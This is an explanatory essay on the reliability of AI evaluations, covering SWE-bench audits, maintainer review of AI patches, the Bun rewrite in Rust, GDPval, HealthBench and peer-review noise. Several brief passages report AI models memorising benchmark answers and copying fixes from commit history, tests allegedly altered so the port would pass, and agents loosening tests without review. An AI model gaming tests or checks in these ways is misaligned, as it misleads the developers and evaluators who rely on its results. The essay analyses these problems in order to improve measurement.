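OpenAI tried to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

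OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit, published in February 2026, found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of the problems (59.4%).

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular implementation. In one problem, the task was to make pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, a developer had fixed three bugs in a function in the mathematics library SymPy, and the description covered only one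 of them, but the tests checked all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that o3, a strong model, kept failing, and tests that reject correct patches are one cause of such failures. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit doesn't establish how many of the other 362 are faulty. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because it excluded any problem that o3 reliably passed with a wrong patch.

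Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. If a test requires one exact name, a model that works out its own solution fails for using a different name, so a model that memorized the original fix can look better than it should.

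### A score of 80% on a benchmark that is 30% broken

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

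This audit began with every task. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and some attempts by AI models, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the AI analysis, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Both figures describe the whole benchmark much better than the 59.4% describes SWE-bench Verified. They may still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

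Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions tend to make correct work fail. The fourth fault is low coverage, where the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

If the tests for every broken task had rejected correct work, no model could have scored much more than 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so models must have passed many of the broken tasks. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Models can also cheat by copying fixes from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis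 had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models did this.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit on the forum LessWrong, covered the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate is higher, but it includes tasks whose main fault was low test coverage, which makes the tests lenient but leaves the tasks solvable. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, so the audits largely agree.

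### Four maintainers and 296 patches

A benchmark with flawless tests would still measure only whether patches pass them. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four active *maintainers* whether they would accept patches. Maintainers look after a project and decide which changes to merge into its main code. The four came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench.

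The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years before. Most of the rejected fixes were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the human fixes at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats 68% as the most a model could be expected to achieve, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

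After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjusted figure is fairer if maintainers are equally inconsistent in judging human and AI patches. But some of the human patches may have been rejected because a project's standard had risen since they were first merged, and METR's data can't separate that from inconsistency.

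Some rejected patches didn't properly resolve the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The number of acceptable patches barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many more of Claude 4 Opus's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

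METR also gave maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, to check whether the tests had rejected acceptable work. It found such a mistake on only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found faulty tests in most of the problems that o3 struggled with. But METR's sample is small, and maintainers reject many patches for other reasons, so a patch that a narrow test wrongly fails may well fail review too.

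The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. However, the maintainers ignored their usual requirement that patches include new tests, which made acceptance easier. Newer models may do better. METR found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference isn't statistically significant among models that were the best available at release.

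### Twice as many pull requests

METR's maintainers knew their decisions had no consequences, and they had time to read each patch. Reviewers in a company have to keep up with what their colleagues submit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was merged *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them.

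The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the end of that period, AI wrote about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI, after comparing developers' output before and after they adopted it and allowing for company-wide changes.

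Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is reasonable, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that reverted earlier changes, usually because something had broken, fell slightly.

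Merge rates could stay flat because code quality held steady, or because the code got worse while review became more lenient. For example, suppose reviewers always accept 97% of good changes, but the share of changes that are good falls from 90% to 80%, and the share of bad changes that reviewers accept rises from 30% to 60%. The merge rate stays at about 90%, but accepted bad changes rise from 3% to 12% of all submissions. He et al. make the same point without the numbers, and regard what happens after merging as better evidence.

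Reverts are better evidence because they don't depend on the original reviewer, but someone still has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change, which probably happens less when fewer people have read the code. Most reverts respond to faults that show up quickly, not to a design that makes the software harder to change two years later. A developer with an AI assistant may also find it easier to patch a fault than to revert the change that caused it.

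He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers had no issue-tracker data to settle this, but they found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks.

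Some evidence also suggests that reviewers didn't simply approve AI code without scrutiny. When humans did review AI-written pull requests, they left about 9% more comments than on comparable human-written ones and took about 20% longer to merge them. The evidence supports the conclusion of He and colleagues that quality did not drop suddenly. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion that quality held steady, because the standard for accepting a change clearly shifted.

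Other studies disagree about how far review has declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the code repositories of 224 organisations that develop or use AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 points lower for AI-assisted ones. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the difference.

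*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged, and that the share of AI agents' work merged without review was falling. The second study gives every project equal weight, so a few very busy projects with little review would barely affect its result.

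In the same study, projects that merged unreviewed work skipped review for 25% of the agents' bug fixes but 69% of their changes to tests, presumably because a change to a test can't break the program for its users. But if an agent loosens a test and nobody notices, every later change only has to meet a lower standard.

### A million assertions and 19 regressions

An existing test suite did most of the checking when Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust prevents many such mistakes because its compiler rejects code that contains them.

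*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The translation added about a million lines, far more than one person could review. Sumner read parts of it alongside the original and had separate copies of Claude look for faults in every change, but he merged it only after the whole test suite passed on every platform.

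The suite contained about 60,000 tests with more than a million assertions, each comparing one result with an expected value. Bun's developers had written it in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called this crucial to the port. Most companies that want to translate an old program don't have a suite this thorough, or one that doesn't depend on the language the program is written in.

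By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 *regressions*, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. He says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig added a file to a list and checked that this had worked. The Rust line looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from the builds that users run, and the step that added the file was removed with it. Automatic reloading then failed for some web projects, although it worked in the developers' debugging builds.

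In another case, the translation left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. A third fault made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". All three got past more than a million assertions. Test writers tend to cover mistakes that people have made before or can easily imagine, and nobody writing tests for a Zig program had reason to anticipate mistakes in translating it into Rust.

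People also disagree about whether the tests stayed the same. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted in the port. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics had found tests changed so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting faults the Zig version didn't have. Both accounts can be true, because a test can be changed without being skipped or deleted. Some changes would be legitimate, for example where a test relied on a detail of the old version, but someone has to read each change to decide.

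Passing the tests didn't make Bun ready for release. Sumner wrote that when he merged the rewrite, he was confident enough to commit to it but not to release it. His team then put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review. They also expanded their *fuzzing* to cover all the code that reads files and scripts. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find ones that break it. By July the new fuzzer had run that code 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes.

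Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, reports that open pull requests from the project's bot nearly doubled in 18 days in July, from 1,277 to 2,475. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, reports that the whole project had more than 5,000 open pull requests by mid-August and lists a series of missed release dates. Both writers are critics, and an open pull request may add a feature rather than fix a fault. The stable version came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Bun (2026) says this version fixes over 2,900 issues and passes 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the established program that Bun aims to replace. Those issues include faults from before the port, so the total doesn't show how many the port introduced.

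Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding tool, had already been running on some of the rewritten code since 17 June. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed a difference, apart from a faster start. He works for Anthropic, but a serious fault in a tool with so many users would have been hard to hide.

The test suite checked whether the new Bun behaved as its developers expected the old one to, so it couldn't show whether the old code was well designed. Zig's creator, Kelley, says in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the code quality was already the main problem. Kelley has an obvious interest in defending his language, but Sumner agrees that the port deliberately copied the original's structure, which he planned to improve after the release. In July about 4% of the Rust code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that the program handles memory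 correctly.

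## How is specialist analysis graded when there is no answer key?

Researchers who measure AI systems on work such as legal briefs, nursing care plans and sales forecasts rely on experts' judgement, which they usually collect through pairwise comparisons or rubrics. A test suite for a program may be incomplete, but it normally produces the same result each time it is run on the same code. Nobody can write one for a legal brief or a care plan, because many different versions could be good and the best one depends partly on who will use it.

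In a *pairwise comparison*, an expert reads two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one. The comparison is blind if the expert doesn't know who or what produced each piece. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with points, and the grader decides which criteria the work meets.

### Two memos about a lease

When an expert compares two pieces of work, their preference shows which is better but not whether either is good enough. Suppose two memos advise a tenant on ending a lease, and both overlook that the deadline for giving notice has passed. The expert may still prefer the memo with the clearer reasoning, and the system that wrote it wins the comparison, although neither memo is useful to the tenant. The preference also combines everything that influenced the expert, from legal reasoning to page layout. One advantage is that the expert can reward a strength that nobody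 thought of in advance.

A rubric can set a minimum standard. If one criterion requires the correct deadline, both memos fail it. But someone has to think of including the deadline before grading starts, and decide how many points each criterion is worth and what the pass mark is. If the deadline is worth one point out of ten, a memo that gets it wrong can still score 90%. A criterion such as "explains the risks clearly" also leaves the grader to make much the same judgement as they would without a rubric.

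### GDPval's 44 occupations

OpenAI used pairwise comparisons for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work named after gross domestic product. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they picked up to five occupations with the highest total earnings among those that consist mostly of digital tasks. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists them all, including lawyers, pharmacists, mechanical engineers, social workers, film editors and concierges.

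Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced in response. In one, a concierge at a private golf club has to write an illustrated guide to its reservation system. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and each went through about five rounds of human review.

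Experts from the relevant occupation then graded AI work on a public subset of 220 tasks. They compared it with the human deliverable without being told which was which, and explained their choices. Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each one. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

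| Model | Reported | Wins or ties against the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models in the original study, where GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and GPT-4o had 12.5%. The *GDPval* poster for the 2026 ICLR conference then reported roughly 74% for the best model. The later figures, from April, come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

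The poster describes 50% as parity, but parity is higher if ties count in the model's favour. If a model and an expert were equally good and graders called 20% of comparisons ties, the model would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is well above any plausible parity line, so graders tended to like its work at least as much as the experts'.

Comparing a model's work with a human's doesn't show how much of the model's work was fit for use. Patwardhan and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they asked more experts to re-examine comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the new ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the experts preferred GPT-5's version. The remaining ratings, nearly half, were "acceptable but subpar", so many of the losing deliverables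 would have been usable. A model can also win with unusable work if the human deliverable is worse.

Presentation accounts for some of the wins. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points with a prompt that mostly told it to check its files for errors and poor formatting. Clients care about legible slides, but the gain doesn't mean that GPT-5 got better at accounting or nursing.

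The tasks are also better specified than much real work, where a professional often has to work out what the client wants before starting. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

Checking takes up much of the time that AI might save. On the 220 tasks, experts needed about 404 minutes per task and 109 minutes to assess a deliverable for the first time. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviews each of GPT-5's deliverables and redoes the ones that fall short, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone.

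Rankings can depend on the method. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted GDPval's tasks for its own comparison and reported the results as Elo ratings. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. On a separate test of reasoning over professional documents, Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts and Sol in 27%. The tasks also differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the method, but a buyer could reasonably choose either model based on them.

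### What 71% agreement allows

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two graders as the average of

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

where *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the two graders' scores for the same deliverable. Two opposite preferences count as no agreement, and a preference and a tie count as half. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on this measure. When a model and a human are evenly matched, graders who choose at random would reach about 50%.

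This level of disagreement limits the score a model can earn. Suppose that one deliverable in every pair is better, there are no ties, and each grader independently picks the better one with probability *q*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². For them to agree 70.8% of the time, *q* must be about 82%. A model that was better on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons.

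At the other extreme, graders might always agree on some clear tasks and effectively choose at random on the rest. Agreement would be 70.8% if about 42% of tasks were clear and graders chose at random on the other 58%. A model that won every clear task and half of the others would score 71%. For any mixture of clear and difficult tasks, the highest possible win rate is between 71% and 82%.

GPT-5.5's 84.9% is above this range, so the graders must have recorded many ties or agreed more often than in 2025. More agreement is plausible if the model's work had become clearly better than the human's. We can't read 84.9% as "better on 85% of tasks" without knowing the share of ties and how often the graders agreed. Small differences between scores are even less informative, since GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to about four tasks if OpenAI used the same 220.

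OpenAI also built a model grader to predict the experts' preferences, and it agreed with them 65.7% of the time. Experts agreed with each other five percentage points more often. Chance agreement is around 50%, so that gap is about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. The grader was based on GPT-5 and matched experts less well on work by capable OpenAI models. OpenAI said in 2025 that the grader wasn't reliable enough to replace the experts.

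### Physicians and tick boxes

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses rubrics. Physicians judged whether a model's reply met a particular criterion, marking it either "met" or "not met". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case combined a conversation, a reply and a criterion, and most had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

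The physicians' agreement rate is higher than GDPval's, but much of it could be chance because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who each marked 77% of criteria as met at random would disagree only 35% of the time. A grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts.

Even a perfect grader would match a randomly chosen physician only between 78% and 87% of the time, by the same reasoning as for GDPval. Agreement with 80% of physicians' verdicts would therefore be almost no evidence of a model grader's quality, because 80% is close both to the score for ticking every box and to the best possible score. Agreement of 95% would suggest that the cases were unusually easy.

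HealthBench partly avoids this problem by using macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. A grader that marks every criterion as met scores about 0.44, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's finding that agreement between physicians, and between physicians and the model, ranged from 55% to 75%. These figures presumably come from a different calculation, since a 22.5% rate of disagreement would imply agreement of about 78%. They support only the claim that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

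Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain very little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician was grading and 15.8% to which criterion they applied. The other 81.8% depended on the individual case or on chance. Excluding the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced somewhat more disagreement than factual ones, but the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Better rubrics might help, but these results give little reason to expect that rewording alone would make physicians agree.

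### The same papers, two committees

Scientific peer review combines both methods. Reviewers score submissions on set criteria, and a committee then picks the best ones. NeurIPS, an AI conference, has twice tested the consistency of its decisions by sending some papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, recall that public discussion focused instead on the committees agreeing on only about half of the papers they accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, they would have agreed on 23.5% of accepted papers.

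*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, from 2021. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers, compared with about 35% if decisions were random. This is consistent with a second committee accepting only half of the papers the first accepted. If each committee accepts 227 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 230, then about 115 of the first committee's 227 are rejected by the second, and 112 are accepted by both.

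Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. The disagreement rate fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting cases where one committee rejected a paper, the other gave it an ordinary acceptance, and either had marked its decision as borderline. But the committees also disagreed about which papers were the very best. One picked 29 papers for the most prestigious presentation slots and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

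A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can do good research, especially if its developer can submit many papers. An acceptance rate over many papers is better evidence, as long as the developer also reports the rejections.

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the text of the 2021 reviews. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a large pool of reviewers would raise. The other committee raised only about a third of the points a given reviewer made. An AI model judged that the papers clearly refuted 18% of the concrete criticisms, but it read the final versions, in which authors may already have fixed the problems.

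Their October 2026 paper proposes giving all reviewers the same checklist. An AI system extracts the checklist from past reviews, keeping only points that someone can settle by reading the paper under review, and fills it in for each new submission. The researchers chose the level of specificity for the items at which reviewers of the same paper overlapped most, compared with reviewers of different papers, and this produced a list of 100.

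They tested it mainly on simulated reviewers, and defined the correct score for a paper as the average from nearly 50 of them. The squared error of a committee is then

variance + bias²

where the variance comes from the luck of who reviews the paper, and the bias is any shift that the checklist causes in everyone's scores. Adding reviewers reduces the variance but not the bias. For committees of three, the checklist cut the error by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on papers from ICLR, another AI conference. Committees without a checklist caught up at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR.

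The researchers had designed each simulated reviewer to attend to only a few issues, so we should expect a shared list to help. The official NeurIPS checklist also did nearly as well as the new one. In a small study, 20 people ranked sets of three papers. They put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the new checklist, barely better than guessing, and 22% with it. But the study counted the 2021 conference's order as correct, and the checklist came from that conference's reviews. The result is therefore evidence that the checklist helps people reproduce NeurIPS's judgement, which may not be the same as helping them recognise good research.

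### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They gave it the central question from an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to review the result as if for a top conference. Because the paper was unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answer. The reviewers also knew the question far better than conference reviewers would, since they had already spent months on it.

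They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about language models' personas and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles its usual input. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, a $3,000 budget for its own usage, and access to computing power for experiments.

The AI completed all the engineering without help. It debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Both reviewers found its literature reviews impressive and its first hypotheses similar to their own. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

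David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had apparently hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and it gave little justification for using so little training data. Viet Nguyen objected to the main conclusion of the other paper. After a few ways of detecting changed data from a model's internal workings failed, the agent had concluded that no such method could work. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

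The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance. They responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked judgement about what makes research publishable. Some co-authors instead attribute the failures to poor reasoning or to the agents sticking with an early idea.

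Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such research. If agents succeeded on half of all such questions, two failures would happen a quarter of the time. By the usual statistical standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

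The reasons for rejection are stronger evidence than the number of rejections. Nguyen's objection isn't a matter of taste, because a few failed attempts can't show that every method would fail. The agent made the same point in its own final review. A second run on the tables question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, also produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution. It did use real changes in data, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial ones. In this study, then, two leading models of mid-2026 could do the engineering but still made basic errors of research judgement. The study doesn't show how common those errors are, or whether later models make them.

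### Noise or several standards?

When experts disagree, we can treat their verdicts as imprecise measurements of one underlying quality, or as the results of applying different standards. Averaging the verdicts makes sense in the first case, but in the second it may hide the difference in standards, which is what we most need to know.

The best argument for averaging reviewers' verdicts is that a paper's acceptance shouldn't depend on which qualified reviewer it happens to get. Liu and colleagues concede that a paper's true quality may not exist and couldn't be observed if it did, so they aim for the average verdict of all eligible reviewers. The average of three independent verdicts has a third of the variance of a single verdict. The NeurIPS data support this approach. A reviewer who misses most of the issues, or criticises a paper for something it doesn't say, is making a mistake rather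 than applying a different standard of good science.

Experts may also disagree because they have different priorities, without anyone making a mistake. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Aroyo and Welty, who trace disagreement to ambiguous material and incomplete instructions as well as to differences between graders. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 overall but was weaker on accuracy. Someone preparing a sales pitch might reasonably prefer Claude's work, while someone calculating a tax bill might prefer GPT-5's, so an average of their verdicts would not reflect what either person needs.

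HealthBench also provides some evidence for this view. When a conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. Suppose a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe but doesn't mention any other medicines. One physician may want the reply to ask about them first, while another accepts general advice with a warning. It would be better to supply the missing information, or to say in the rubric which kind of reply is wanted, than to collect more verdicts for a more precise average.

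Other HealthBench results fit less well with the idea that physicians have consistently different standards. If they did, we would expect the physician's identity to explain more than 2.4% of the variation. Physicians also disagreed no more than usual where medicine has no settled answer, perhaps because they all wanted the reply to admit the uncertainty. They may still have priorities that matter only in particular cases. Borgohain and Mariathas can't distinguish such priorities from inconsistent grading. Doing so would require physicians to grade the same cases again without remembering their first verdicts.

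Asking experts to respond to each other's reasons would also help. If a reviewer withdraws a criticism after someone points to the relevant page, the criticism was a mistake, and averaging would have reduced its effect on the score without removing it. If both experts understand each other and still disagree, whoever commissioned the work has to choose a standard. First Proof's editors did this when they told referees to pass correct proofs however badly written. Until someone chooses, a score should be reported with the spread of verdicts. A report that every expert rates 5 out of 10 has the same average as one that half rate 9 and half rate 1, but only the second might be exactly what a particular client needs.

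## Can AI systems do the checking?

Experts' verdicts are slow and scarce, so AI models already do a lot of grading. For example, OpenAI built a model grader for GDPval, and Jiang and colleagues used one to score their harness on the June First Proof problems. A model can replace the expert by giving the verdict itself or by deciding which work skips expert review. It can also help by pointing out possible faults to an expert, who still gives the verdict. A model that replaces experts has to be compared with them, while one that assists them is useful only if the expert and the model together do better than either alone.

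### A proof cut into modules

*Pseudo-formalisation* is a way to check proofs that nobody has translated into a formal language such as Lean. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, proposed it in May. Formal proofs are easy to check partly because they consist of small units, each of which states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. Pseudo-formalisation copies this structure but keeps ordinary mathematical language. It has four steps:

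1. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each module has premises, a conclusion, and an argument that leads from one to the other. Modules can use each other's conclusions, but not in a circle. The model can then compare the new version with the original and repair any discrepancies.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees that module in full, but only the statements of the modules it relies on, which it assumes are correct.
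3. The model collects the reported errors and gives a verdict, following an instruction about how strict to be. A typo may matter to a journal but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. The solution showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this result as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which is false for a set such as {1, −2}. In a long proof, a reader could easily forget the exact wording of the first result. The rewritten version put both statements together, and the model detected the error.

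Lean's kernel applies fixed rules, but here a language model judges each module and can be wrong. As in autoformalisation, the model can also repair a faulty step while translating it. Comparing the translation with the original proof is meant to prevent this. Without the comparison, results on olympiad problems got worse, but were still better than when a model graded the original proof directly.

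Research papers were much harder. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, with 109 known errors between them. Even after eight runs, the method missed roughly 40% of the known errors. It also reported several errors per paper that didn't match a known one, though some may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned.

### Sixteen of the 39 June solutions

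The most direct comparison with referees used solutions from First Proof's June round. In a single run, pseudo-formalisation found 66% of the errors that the referees identified, while direct grading by the same model, GPT-5.5, found 54%. About three quarters of the errors that each method reported matched one in the referees' reports. The test contained only 24 errors, so the 12-percentage-point difference is about three errors.

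The test used 16 of the 39 solutions. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors. From the others, they kept only solutions that every referee had judged either to need major revisions or to be essentially flawless. This choice makes sense because if one referee reports a gap in a proof and another sees none, nobody can say whether a model that reports the gap is right.

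But the choice also made the test easier. Judging by the numbers, the dropped system was probably Momus, and "major revisions" probably includes outright rejections. If so, the test included all 13 failing solutions from the other three systems, but only three of their 16 passing solutions. At least one referee had asked for revisions to each of the other 13 passing solutions. The model therefore never had to distinguish a small gap from a fatal one, which is often the hardest part of a referee's job.

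With only three correct proofs, the test also gives little evidence about false rejections. A checker that rejected 40% of good proofs would still accept all three about a fifth of the time, and one that rejected every proof would be right about 13 of the 16.

The test may have made the method look worse than it is, because Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' reports as a complete list of errors. A referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list every other fault, so some of the apparent false alarms could be real errors. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list from the reports and decided which of its own findings matched it, and mistakes in either task could have raised or lowered the score.

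### OSVERIFY and the 5% cap

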